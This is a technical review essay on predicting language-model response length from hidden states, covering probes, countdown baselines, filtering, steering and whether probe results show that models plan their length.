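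A similar question affects EGTP's results for GPT-4 and Claude-2 on LMSYS. Both models are closed, and LMSYS contains their text but not their hidden states, so the states must have come from another model. The paper doesn't identify that model, but it may be BERT, which the paper uses to study entropy. EGTP's errors were 87.3 tokens for GPT-4 and 68.3 for Claude-2, which were 9% and 11% lower than those of the next best method, but these results can't show an advantage from using the responding model's own states.

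Wen and colleagues cite both EGTP and ProD but test neither, so their results don't resolve the conflict. In all three papers, the group's own method performs best on average, and each group implemented the competing methods itself. Combining figures from different papers doesn't resolve the conflict either, because the prompts and responses differ.

Comparisons between two baselines are more trustworthy, because the group running the test has no reason to favour either one. For Qwen2.5-7B, EGTP's developers and Wang and colleagues both found the last token better than a plain average, by 19% and 16% respectively, and in every scenario they tested. Wang and colleagues also found it better on all four datasets for Llama-3-8B. Their last-token baseline and Wen and colleagues' MLP baseline both did better than the separate text models in the same tests. A probe on the last token is therefore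 the safest starting point, and a more complicated design should have to beat it on the same prompts and labels.

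## Does the model's state track how much is left while it writes?

The model's hidden state does track how much is left, though predictions made from it have sizeable errors. A linear probe on the newest hidden state predicted the remaining length better than a constant guess for every model and dataset that Merzouk and colleagues tested. It is harder to show that the states gain information about the ending as the response grows, because estimating the total length from the prompt alone and subtracting the tokens already written also works well. The probe's error was lower than that baseline's by more than a token in 13 of 20 cases.

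### Elapsed, remaining and relative progress

A model that has written 300 tokens of a 400-token response has 100 tokens left and is 75% finished. Any two of these four numbers determine the other two, but one alone doesn't. The same 300 tokens could be the first tenth of a 3,000-token response, so a probe that predicts how much the model has written doesn't show that the model's state tracks how much is left.

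The number of tokens written so far is the easiest of the three to predict. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families shorten single sentences, using greedy decoding. They saved the models' internal activations at every response token and trained a small network to predict the token's position in the response from them. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in position that the predictions account for.

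The output of the attention step in the second layer usually predicted the count best, with an R² between 0.94 and 0.99 for 26 of 27 combinations of model and prompt. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters. An R² of 0.99 means that the typical error is about a tenth of the standard deviation. No single number in the activations predicted the count well. In Llama-2-13B, the best one had an R² of only 0.11 when the prompt didn't mention length, and 0.38 when the prompt stated how many tokens to keep and delete.

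Moon and colleagues call these activations length representations, but they used them to predict the length written so far. Their success is unsurprising, since the model receives each token's position as an input and needs only the position where the prompt ended to compute that length. The summaries were also short, so the results don't show how exact the count would be several hundred tokens into a response.

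Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) studied the fraction completed in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*. According to *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, they trained a linear regressor to estimate how far DeepSeek-R1-Distill models had got through their reasoning. Relative progress would be useful for a progress bar, but it is a poor route to a length in tokens. If f is the estimated fraction, the estimated remaining length is

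t × (1 − f) / f.

Suppose a response will have 500 tokens and the estimate of f, the fraction already written, is always too low by 0.05. After 50 tokens, the true fraction is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.05, which implies 950 remaining tokens instead of 450. After 450 tokens, the true fraction is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.85, which implies 79 remaining tokens instead of 50. The same error in f makes the predicted number of remaining tokens too high by 500 near the start and by 29 near the end.

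At the end of the prompt, the fraction is zero for every response, so it gives no information about the total. The EGTP paper nevertheless used this method as a baseline for predicting total length, without explaining how progress was converted into a length. The baseline's average errors were between 364 and 479 tokens on the four models in the paper's main comparison, against 102 to 111 for EGTP. These errors are weak evidence of how well hidden states represent relative progress during reasoning, which the method was designed to measure.

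The remaining length is the most useful of the three for a scheduler, and predicting it is the most direct test of whether a state contains information about text the model hasn't written yet. In *When Will the Tokens End?*, Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025) predicted it at every token. According to Merzouk and colleagues, that study used 1,000 Alpaca prompts and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its two predictors were an MLP on states combined from several layers and a graph network that treated the layers as connected nodes. Merzouk and colleagues then repeated the task with a linear probe, more datasets and two baselines.

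### Why the countdown is the important baseline

Beating a constant guess is a weak result during generation. Suppose every response in a dataset has exactly 200 tokens. The best constant guess for the remaining length is about 100, which is off by 50 tokens on average. A probe that decodes only the number of tokens written so far could subtract it from 200 and make no errors, even if the states contained nothing about the ending of any particular response.

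Since elapsed length is so easy to predict from a model's activations, it must account for some of the probe's advantage over a constant prediction. A control experiment on Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K responses suggests how much. Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe after shuffling the target values among the tokens of each response, so it could still learn that one response was longer than another, but not where in the response a token was. Its error was 67.6 tokens, close to the constant's 70.2, while a normal probe trained in the same run had an error of 34.5. Knowing the overall length of a response is therefore of little use without knowing the position within it.

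The countdown uses both kinds of information but none of the response's hidden states. Results therefore suggest that those states add something to the prompt-only estimate only if a predictor that uses them beats the countdown.

Each cell of the table lists the errors of the constant median, the countdown and the in-generation probe, in that order, averaged over tokens. The best result in each cell is in bold.

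| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 117.8 / **29.8** / 34.4 | 116.5 / **31.6** / 33.4 | 197.5 / 137.8 / **69.5** |
| Countdown | 117.8 / 4.8 / **4.4** | 117.8 / 8.6 / **4.5** | 200.2 / 37.4 / **20.8** |
| GSM8K | 70.2 / 44.0 / **36.6** | 124.3 / 94.5 / **76.7** | 91.7 / 82.9 / **66.9** |
| MATH | 151.2 / 123.3 / **109.9** | 178.8 / 131.9 / **123.1** | 161.4 / 132.2 / **122.2** |
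| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 / **123.3** / 123.6 | 184.8 / **127.2** / 133.5 | 171.1 / 141.1 / **138.6** |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 / **129.1** / 131.5 | 219.0 / **191.8** / 196.0 | 179.7 / 158.2 / **133.6** |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 / 60.9 / **50.1** | 151.0 / 140.9 / **116.8** | not run |

The probe had a lower error than the constant baseline in all 20 cells. Compared with the countdown baseline, its error was lower by more than a token in 13 cells, within a token in two (Llama on Countdown and MMLU-Pro), and higher by 1.8 to 6.4 tokens in the other five. Ten of the 13 wins were on natural-language datasets, where the probe's error was 2% to 19% lower than the countdown baseline's.

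Most of the improvement over the constant therefore didn't require looking at the response. For Llama on GSM8K, the countdown's error was 26 tokens lower than the constant's, and the in-generation probe's error was another 7 tokens lower.

The probe's five losses to the countdown don't show that the states lacked the information. The countdown receives the exact number of tokens written, while the probe has to extract that number, and everything else it uses, from the state. When Llama counts down to zero, the current number determines how much is left, but when it counts up to n, the probe needs the difference between n and the current number. This probably explains why the probe's error was 4.4 tokens on the Countdown task and 34.4 on Count. A predictor that received the prompt-only estimate, the exact token count and the current state might do better than either method alone.

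The exact score of 13 wins, two ties and five losses also isn't very reliable. Merzouk and colleagues count a difference of up to one token as a tie because retraining with another random seed changed the errors by less than that. But when they retrained the same kind of probe for their experiments on transfer between datasets, some errors changed by much more. For Olmo on OpenThoughts-1k, the error fell from 196.0 tokens to 178.0, which would turn a loss into a clear win.

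### What a win against the countdown means

Another possible explanation for the wins is that the countdown starts from an unnecessarily poor estimate. The prompt-only probe learns from one hidden state per response, while the in-generation probe on GSM8K learns from about 230. With so many more examples, the in-generation probe may have become better at extracting information already present at the end of the prompt.

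The prompt determines the length on Count, yet the in-generation probe's error for Mistral was half the countdown's. This is probably because the prompt-only probe extracted the number poorly, not because the response contained new information about it. On most datasets, Mistral also had the least accurate prompt-only estimates of any model relative to the constant, and it was the only model on which the in-generation probe always beat the countdown.

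On GSM8K, even a perfect prompt-only predictor would be off by 30 to 35 tokens for Llama because sampling is random. Counting down from its estimate would give a similar error, probably between 30 and 40 tokens when averaged over tokens. The in-generation probe's error was 36.6 tokens, which is within that range. The probe may have used information from the response, but the average error alone doesn't prove it.

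Plotting error by position would help to show whether the in-generation probe is merely better trained or the response adds information. A probe that is merely better trained should have its full advantage over the countdown at the first response token. If the response adds information, the gap should widen as the model writes, because a countdown keeps its initial error until it reaches zero.

Larger models might give a clearer result. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the in-generation probe had an error of 32.8 tokens, against 85.8 for the constant, a ratio of 0.38 compared with 0.52 for Llama. Merzouk and colleagues give no countdown result for Qwen3-32B, but its prompt-only probe had an error of 49.5 tokens. For their three main models, the countdown's error on GSM8K was always somewhat higher than the prompt-only probe's. If that also holds for Qwen3-32B, the in-generation probe's error was at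 least a third lower than the countdown's. However, Merzouk and colleagues trained these probes only once.

### How averaging changes the comparison

For Llama on TriviaQA, Merzouk and colleagues found that the prompt-only probe was 24% more accurate than a constant prediction when they scored it once per response. The countdown starts from the same estimates, but it was no more accurate than a constant prediction when they averaged over tokens.

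This is probably because long responses have more weight in the average over tokens. A 500-token answer counts ten times as much as a 50-token answer in that average, but the same in the average over responses. If the prompt-only probe predicts ordinary answers well but badly underestimates the few long ones, the average over tokens will mostly reflect those underestimates.

Which of two predictors has the lower MAE can depend on whether the error is averaged over tokens or over requests. Suppose one predictor has a mean error of 5 tokens on a 10-token response and 200 on a 1,000-token response. Its MAE is 198 over tokens and 102.5 over requests. A second predictor with mean errors of 40 and 180 tokens on the same responses has a lower MAE over tokens, 179, but a higher one over requests, 110.

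Merzouk and colleagues average the error over tokens, while Wen and colleagues average it over requests, so their in-generation errors aren't comparable. Both averages are valid. Averaging over tokens gives the typical error at a random moment on a busy server, where long responses take up most of the time, and averaging over requests gives the typical error for a user's request.

### Predictors built for serving

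OUTLETS, the length predictor that Wen and colleagues built on a draft model, can also update its estimate at every token. The table compares its errors before and during generation with those of an MLP probe on the main model's states.

| Model | Dataset | OUTLETS, before → during | MLP probe, before → during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | ShareGPT | 100.1 → 63.8 | 109.5 → 72.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Alpaca | 53.4 → 31.8 | 56.9 → 39.1 |
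| Llama-3.2-1B | LMSYS | 69.6 → 41.7 | 73.6 → 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ShareGPT | 80.6 → 67.6 | 84.9 → 90.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 46.0 → 39.4 | 46.8 → 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LMSYS | 70.6 → 38.8 | 92.4 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | ShareGPT | 186.7 → 117.1 | 210.8 → 158.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alpaca | 172.1 → 94.0 | 189.0 → 117.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LMSYS | 166.8 → 103.2 | 189.1 → 130.6 |

During generation, OUTLETS had a 12% to 26% lower error than the MLP probe in all nine cases. Training the same network on length alone, without the drafting task, reduced the error by a further 3% to 12%. The two versions were about equally good at predicting length before generation. Wen and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on length has enough examples to specialise when every token has a target.

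The OUTLETS paper takes the drop in its prediction error, for example from 80.6 to 67.6 tokens, as evidence that the draft model's states track the response's progress. Supporting that conclusion requires a comparison with a countdown baseline, which the study doesn't include, because the error can shrink along with the remaining length even if the predictor learns nothing.

With request averaging, a countdown's error could not have exceeded the prompt-only error, but it would usually have been only a little lower. If the first estimate is too high by e tokens, the countdown is too high by e at every token until the response ends. If the estimate is too low by e, the countdown is off by e until it reaches zero, and then the error falls by one with each token. For example, an estimate of 300 for a 400-token response gives an error of 100 for the first 300 tokens and about 50 on average for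 the last 100. The average over the response is about 87.5, compared with a prompt-only error of 100.

For Llama-3.1-8B on ShareGPT and Alpaca, the MLP probe was less accurate during generation than before it, so a countdown from its own first estimate would have done better. OUTLETS did better than a countdown would have in most cases. In seven of the nine, its error fell by 36% to 45%. For a countdown's error to fall that much, its first estimates would have to be too low by more than 70% of the response's length on average, which is implausible for predictors this accurate. It is less clear whether OUTLETS beat a countdown in the other two cases, both for Llama-3.1-8B, where its error fell by 14% and 16%.

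The LMSYS results also make it unlikely that the in-generation predictor is better only because it has more training examples. Both Llama models had more than 650,000 training responses on LMSYS, so the prompt-only predictor also had plenty of data, yet OUTLETS's error still fell by 40% and 45%. This is better evidence than the GSM8K comparison that the states during generation make more information about the ending available, although it comes from a trained draft network rather than a linear probe on frozen states.

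EGTP also has a version that runs during generation, called progressive length prediction. At each step, it predicts the remaining length from the vector computed from the prompt and the hidden states of the tokens written so far. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* describes combining these by simple concatenation, or joining the vectors end to end. The input would then grow with every token, but the prediction network needs an input of fixed size, so the description must leave out a step.

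Renewing the length estimate as the model writes is meant for reinforcement learning, where the system samples several responses to the same prompt. Because the prompt is identical, a predictor can only tell these responses apart by using the responses themselves. On the reinforcement-learning samples in ForeLen, renewing the estimate reduced the error for Qwen2.5-7B from 95.2 to 80.9 tokens (15%).

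This test has no countdown baseline either. However, the error fell fastest in the first few steps and then levelled off, whereas a countdown's error on a long response stays the same until the count reaches zero. The early drop therefore suggests that the first part of a response contains useful information about its length. That would make sense for mathematics problems, where the opening sentences often show which method the model has chosen. Better training could also explain an advantage that appears so early.

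### Smoothing the estimates

Estimates from single tokens can vary sharply from one step to the next. A probe might predict 90 remaining tokens, then 40, then 85, although the true number falls by one at each step. Shahout and colleagues saw large variation of this kind and added a filter that combines each new estimate with the earlier ones.

The filter keeps its own probabilities for the probe's ten length ranges, or bins, each 51.2 tokens wide, and updates them as follows.

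1. It starts with the probabilities that the probe gives for the prompt.
2. After each new token, it moves a small share of the probability in each bin to the bin below. The remaining length has fallen by one, and if it is equally likely to be anywhere in its bin, the chance that it has just crossed the lower edge is 1/51.2, or about 2%.
3. It multiplies the result by the probe's new probabilities, bin by bin.
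4. It divides the products by their sum so that they add up to 1.
5. It takes the expected value of the new probabilities as its estimate in tokens.

The next table shows one update with three bins instead of ten. The lowest bin keeps all its probability here because there is no bin below it.

| | 0 to 51 tokens | 51 to 102 tokens | 102 to 154 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous probabilities | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
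| After moving 1/51.2 down | 0.210 | 0.496 | 0.294 |
| New reading from the probe | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.105 | 0.149 | 0.059 |
| New probabilities | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The previous probabilities give an estimate of 82 tokens, and the new reading alone gives 61. The filter's new estimate is 69, so it moves only part of the way towards the new reading.

In Shahout and colleagues' version, the lowest bin also loses 1/51.2 of its probability at each step. That share is the chance that the response would have ended by now. Since the response is still going, the filter can discard that share and rescale the rest. In the example, including this loss would change the new probabilities by less than half a percentage point. The appendix prints the transition matrix the wrong way round, so using it with the formula in the main text would move probability towards longer remaining lengths.

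Some of the filter's simplifications could matter more. For example, it doesn't track how long the remaining length has been in a bin. Once the remaining length enters a bin 51.2 tokens wide, it must leave after about 51 tokens, but without new readings the filter would still give a 36% chance that it was in the bin.

Multiplying the readings is also correct only if they are independent evidence. Successive hidden states are computed from nearly the same text, so their readings tend to share errors. Suppose the filter starts with equal probabilities and receives the reading (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) ten times in a row. Ignoring the small shifts between bins, it would assign the lowest bin a probability of 99%. If all ten readings reflect the same evidence, the correct probability is still 50%.

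Every response passes through the lowest bin before it ends, so that bin is over-represented in the training data, and the probe's probabilities already reflect this. Multiplying those probabilities at every token counts the imbalance again each time, which should push the estimates towards short remaining lengths. A standard Bayesian filter would first divide each probability by its bin's overall frequency.

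Despite these problems, the smoothed estimates were much better than those of a separate BERT model that received only the prompt, whose error on Alpaca was 2.66 times as large. To compare the two methods at each stage of a response, Shahout and colleagues counted down from BERT's estimate, subtracting one for every token written. Because this countdown started from a different model's estimate, the comparison combines the benefit of using hidden states with the benefit of updating the estimate. Comparing the smoothed estimates with a countdown from the Llama probe's own estimate for the prompt would separate the two.

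Updating the estimate at every token adds only about 0.03% to the computation. Shahout and colleagues note that a system could instead update it every few tokens.

### The jump at "Wait"

A probe's estimate of the remaining length can rise as the model writes, unlike a countdown. A good place to look for a rise is where the model abandons an answer and starts again, which reasoning models often mark with the word "Wait".

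Merzouk and colleagues looked for these jumps in Qwen3-4B's responses to GSM8K. They chose this model because the other models rarely corrected themselves on such easy problems. Llama-3.1-8B never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 responses, and Qwen3-32B wrote it three times. Qwen3-4B wrote it 55 times across 45 of its 1,287 responses.

At "Wait", the probe's estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens relative to the previous token. It fell by an average of 0.7 at 100 control tokens, which came from similar positions in other responses on which the probe was similarly accurate. The estimate rose in 95% of the "Wait" cases and 48% of the controls. Of the 7,938 different tokens in the responses, "Wait" had the largest average increase.

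Merzouk and colleagues illustrate this with a response picked from those with the largest errors. The model had just written an answer, "25 years old", and the probe's estimate of the tokens remaining had dropped to between 6 and 71. At "Wait", the estimate rose to 277, and it stayed between 194 and 271 over the next six tokens. Even the higher estimate was far too low, because 802 tokens remained at that point.

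The estimate may jump because the model's state reflects that it has found a mistake and has more work to do. Or the probe may have learned that "Wait" usually comes before a long continuation, and may raise its estimate whenever it detects that word. The controls don't separate these explanations, because they match the position and the probe's accuracy but not the word. The estimate stayed high for several tokens after "Wait", so the probe wasn't responding only to the current token. This doesn't rule out the second explanation, because later states can still draw on "Wait" through attention.

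A better control would use "Wait" in a sentence that isn't a correction, such as an instruction to wait ten minutes in a problem about trains. It would also help to check whether the estimate rises more before longer continuations. If it rose by the same amount regardless of how much the model went on to write, the word itself would be the more likely cause.

The result also comes from one model, one dataset and one word. All 55 cases were in the half of the responses on which the probe was least accurate, and 53 were in the worst quarter. This is partly expected, because a response that starts again is longer than it seemed, so the probe will have underestimated its length up to that point. But nobody has yet shown the jump in responses where the probe's estimates are otherwise good.

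Merzouk and colleagues want to use such jumps to check whether a model's visible reasoning is genuine. If a model writes "Wait" and the estimated remaining length doesn't rise, the model might not really be changing course. The probe can't support that use until a test separates the effect of the word from that of a real change of course.

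## Does a successful length probe show that the model plans its length?

No. A successful length probe shows that the hidden states contain information about length, but planning would require more than that. Three claims are easy to run together here:

- A probe can predict the response's length from the hidden state.
- The state contains an estimate of length itself, and not only other features that tend to go with long or short responses.
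- The model uses that estimate when it writes.

Probes have predicted response length on new prompts. It is less clear whether the hidden states contain an estimate of length itself, and no test has shown that a model uses such an estimate when it answers an ordinary question.

The counting tasks show that a probe can predict a response's length even when the model doesn't need to plan it. When Llama-3.1-8B counts from 0 to 300, it writes about 600 tokens, and a probe can predict this fairly well from the prompt. But the model can stop in the right place just by comparing the last number it wrote with the number in the prompt, without representing the total token count.

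### Predicting length from the kind of request

A probe can predict length quite well just by telling a request for a limerick from a request for an essay.

Merzouk and colleagues checked how much of their probe's accuracy could be explained by simple features of the prompt. They used a regression to predict the total length of Llama's GSM8K responses from the prompt's length and words, without hidden states. The words came from a list of 5,000 terms, with less weight on those that appear in many prompts.

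| Information used | MAE in tokens |
|---|---|
| None (constant median) | 58.7 |
| Prompt length | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Prompt length and words | 50.5 |
| Hidden states (linear probe) | 42.3 |

The regression on length and words achieved half of the probe's improvement over the constant. The other half requires information that word counts miss, which could be an estimate of length or a better description of the problem. For example, Dong and colleagues found that probes could predict the number of reasoning steps in a mathematics solution from the prompt-end state. A length probe on GSM8K might be using the number of steps. One could test this by checking whether the probe still predicts length among problems whose solutions have the same number of steps.

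Other evidence suggests that probes rely heavily on information about the request. Milios and Pal predicted the lengths of large models' responses from the hidden states of a much smaller model, and those states can't contain the larger models' plans. Zheng, Ren and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B predicted the lengths of Vicuna's responses as well as Vicuna did.

Merzouk and colleagues ran the regression only on GSM8K, where all the prompts are math word problems. On a set of general requests, simple features might explain a larger share of a probe's accuracy.

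### Shuffled labels

The probe may also have memorised associations from its training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily a probe can do this. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Information about grammar doesn't help predict random labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's label.

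A linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly in the real task and 71.2% in the control task. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% in the real task and 92.8% in the control task. The MLP's success is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo's states, because it could have learned almost any labels. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control accuracy to 80.6% and left the real accuracy at 97.2%. This supports the results from the length probes of Dong and colleagues, which were MLPs but needed only about 16 hidden units.

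Merzouk and colleagues adapted this idea to the remaining length, using two controls. On Llama's GSM8K responses, the normal probe had an error of 34.5 tokens. The error was 67.6 tokens for the probe trained on lengths shuffled within each response, and 66.5 for the one trained on lengths shuffled among all the tokens in a training batch.

This control is weaker than the original. Hewitt and Liang score a control probe on the random labels, which shows how much it can memorise. Merzouk and colleagues score theirs on the true lengths, where a probe trained on shuffled lengths will do badly however much it has memorised. The result confirms that the normal probe relies on a real link between states and lengths, but doesn't show what that link is. A probe that detected only the kind of request and the number of tokens written would also pass this test. The prompt-only probe had no shuffled control.

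A linear probe can construct its answer from weak features, because a weighted sum can combine thousands of them. Hewitt and Liang's probe was linear and still got 71.2% of the random labels right. So Merzouk and colleagues' other argument, that their probe can't do this because it is linear, goes too far.

### Testing a probe on other datasets

If a probe has only learned what goes with long responses in one dataset, it should fail on others. Merzouk and colleagues tested each of their in-generation probes on datasets it hadn't trained on. They counted a probe as successful if its error was lower than the error from always predicting the new dataset's median. Across the three models, probes trained on natural-language datasets succeeded in 29 of 44 cases, but those trained on counting tasks succeeded in only 2 of 28.

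The table shows the results for Llama. Each number is the probe's error divided by the error of the constant median, so anything below 1 is a success. The diagonal, in italics, shows each probe's result on its own dataset.

| Trained on | Count | Countdown | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | *0.30* | 0.84 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Countdown | 1.56 | *0.04* | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
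| GSM8K | 1.11 | 1.27 | *0.55* | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.91 | *0.70* | 0.78 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.54 | 0.77 | *0.73* |

Merzouk and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the variety of the training data. In a counting task, one feature of the prompt determines the length, so the probe can use any direction in the hidden states that varies with this feature, even one unrelated to length in other tasks. Natural-language prompts vary much more, so the probe has to find a direction that works for many of them, and this direction also works for counting.

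The Countdown probe's failure on Count fits this explanation. At two tokens per number, a probe could predict the remaining length on Countdown by doubling the current number. On Count, the same rule would be off by about 200 tokens on average. The actual probe's error was 4 tokens on Countdown and 184 on Count, so it may have learned a similar rule. A probe can evidently be very accurate on one task without detecting a general representation of length.

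Variety also seems to matter more than the amount of data. Each counting task has 301 prompts, and OpenThoughts-1k had only about 500 training prompts for Llama after unfinished responses were removed. Yet the OpenThoughts-1k probe succeeded on three of the four other datasets in the table.

The successes of the natural-language probes are harder to interpret, because the constant median is a weak baseline during generation. Ten of the 29 successes were on counting tasks, where the number of tokens already written may explain most of them. Llama's responses to these tasks range evenly from almost 0 to about 600 tokens. After t tokens, the remaining length is equally likely to be anything up to 600 − t. The best guess is half of that, and its average error is

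(600 − t) / 4.

Only the longer responses reach the later positions, so 600 − t averages 400 over all tokens, which gives an average error of 100. A predictor that knew only the number of tokens written could therefore reach an error of 100 tokens, compared with 118 for the constant. The best natural-language probes for Llama had errors of 100.4 on Count and 101.0 on Countdown. For Olmo, whose counting responses have similar lengths, the best errors were 103.5 and 105.0. None of these nine successes for Llama and Olmo required any information about when the response would end. (The tenth was for Mistral, which uses more tokens per number.)

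The other 19 successes came from 26 attempts to transfer a probe between natural-language datasets. These are better evidence, especially where the transferred probe was nearly as accurate as one trained on the target dataset, as with MMLU-Pro and OpenThoughts-1k. But a countdown would again be a more informative baseline than a constant. On OpenThoughts-1k, Llama's MMLU-Pro probe had an error of 147 tokens, compared with 188 for the constant and 129 for a countdown from that dataset's own prompt-only estimates.

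Dong and colleagues tested whether length probes transfer between two datasets, UltraChat and AlpacaEval, by training on one and testing on the other. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any tokens, so they couldn't rely on the number written so far. Their predictions were less accurate on the new dataset but still had strong positive correlations with the true lengths, more so for chat models than for base models. Dong and colleagues conclude that the probes detect general patterns rather than quirks of one dataset, which seems right. However, both datasets contain general requests, and a request for a story tends to get a long response in either one. The test therefore doesn't show that the probes detect length itself, since they could be detecting the type of request.

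### When the prompt sets a length

The best evidence that a model can represent and use length itself comes from tasks in which the prompt states or implies a length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always matched target lengths under 11 words exactly, but was less precise for longer ones.

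To find out where the model stores the target length, Dunefsky and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state from one run of the model with the corresponding state from another. In one example, the model had written the first 7 words of a 12-word sentence, and it began with the same 7 words when the prompt asked for 8. They copied the state at the token "-word" from the 8-word prompt into the 12-word run. This made the model much more likely to write "telescope" next, which would end the sentence at 8 words. The swap worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect in later layers.

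In layer 18, Dunefsky and colleagues found three attention heads (the units that move information between positions) that take information from the "-word" token. They call these countdown heads because the heads' combined output grew as the sentence approached its target length, whatever that length was.

The model also inferred lengths that the prompt never stated. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third string would be about as long. Replacing the states at the ends of the first two strings with states from shorter strings made it predict a shorter third string. The heads' representations of length were similar for random strings, DNA sequences and requests for sentences. These texts have little else in common, so the similarity is good evidence that the heads represent length itself.

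These experiments involved sentences of up to about 24 words and strings of up to 50 characters, each with a definite target. A model asked why oceans matter is given no such target. It might set one for itself and count down to it in the same way, but the experiments don't test this. A convincing test would use the approach of Dunefsky and colleagues, who changed a state that the model had produced naturally and saw the length change with it.

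### Steering and the missing ablation

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether their probe's direction affects the length of ordinary responses. They added a scaled copy of the probe's weights for one layer to that layer's hidden state at every position while Llama-3.1-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. At layer 24, subtracting the vector shortened the typical response to as little as 0.65 times its normal length, and adding it lengthened the typical response to as much as 1.21 times. The mean length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. However, they chose this layer and range after trying three layers. At layer 8, adding a small amount of the vector made responses shorter instead of longer, and at layer 16, it made 67% of them reach the 1,024-token limit. They didn't measure whether the answers were still correct. They also didn't test a random direction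 of the same size, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction.

Other studies have found similar effects with directions obtained in other ways. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), the amount of a "halt" vector added correlated with response length at −0.60, while an unrelated control vector of the same size had almost no effect (0.09). Sheng and colleagues also changed the number of reasoning tokens by adding a vector, but accuracy fell when the reasoning became shorter. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that moderate steering changed reasoning length fairly smoothly with little loss of accuracy, but that strong steering to prolong the reasoning produced loops instead of useful work. It is therefore plausible that some directions control length specifically, although Merzouk and colleagues haven't shown this for theirs.

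Even a well-controlled steering effect wouldn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Steering along any direction that makes the end-of-sequence (EOS) token more likely will shorten a response, whether or not the model relies on that direction without steering. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether the model uses it requires patching or ablating the natural activity along the direction.

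In an ablation, one would leave the prompt alone and remove only the differences along the probe's direction. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, h is a hidden state, and c is the average of h · u over many prompts, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · u − c) u.

Suppose the value of h · u is 2 for a problem that normally gets a 150-token answer and 5 for one that gets 400 tokens, and the average is 3.5. The ablation sets both values to 3.5 and leaves the rest of each state unchanged. If the model uses this value to control the length of its answers, the two answers should become more similar in length; otherwise, they should stay near 150 and 400 tokens. Repeating the ablation along random directions would provide the missing control.

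The ablation should use a probe trained on a single layer. Merzouk and colleagues steered with a probe trained on all layers together, and one layer's part of that probe isn't a length estimate by itself. A negative result could also mean that the model keeps the same information elsewhere. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, changing the state at the last word of a rhyming couplet's first line changed the rhyme that followed, but changing the state at the line break did not. Ablating only the last prompt token could similarly miss a length estimate that the model takes from earlier tokens, so the ablation should cover the whole prompt and the response.

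### What counts as planning

Dong and colleagues count a model as planning a property of its response if a probe can predict that property from the prompt-end state with non-trivial accuracy. By this definition, length probes do show planning. But most readers will take "planning" to mean that the plan affects what the model writes, and Dong and colleagues list whether it does as an open question. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their results because they haven't shown that the model uses the length estimate. They describe the jump in the estimate at "Wait" as the closest existing test of this, but the jump doesn't show that the changed estimate affects the rest of the response.

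*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) criticises Dong and colleagues' definition. If a model always writes the same token, or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although neither task requires planning. The paper argues that a planning model must represent a goal and work backwards from it to write text that leads there. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires the model to have an internal feature that represents a later word and influences the words leading up to it.

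These definitions concern particular words, but they also apply to length. A planned length should affect more than when EOS appears. If a model plans to write 100 tokens about the oceans, it should choose fewer points, or explain them more briefly, than if it plans to write 400. Changing the estimate before the response starts should therefore change these choices from early on. If the change only made the model stop sooner, the estimate would affect when the response ends but not what comes before.

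I think Merzouk and colleagues' more cautious wording is better. Dong and colleagues' definition is clear, but under it, Llama would also count as planning 600 tokens when all it has to do is stop at 300.

### Preparing for later tokens

Training a model to predict the next token can also reward it for preparing for later tokens, including those at the end of its response. Later positions draw on earlier hidden states, so an error on a later token also changes how the model learns to compute those earlier states.

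*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a hidden state can come to contain useful information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something to predict the next token, and it happens to help with later tokens too.

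Suppose a prompt asks for a bedtime story. A feature for "children's story" helps the model choose "Once" as the first word and also helps with the words that follow. A probe could use this breadcrumb to predict the response's length. An estimate of 400 tokens would do little to help the model choose "Once", but it might help later, when the model could either end the story or introduce another character. If the model computed that estimate at the end of the prompt, it would be pre-caching, which is closer to what people mean by planning.

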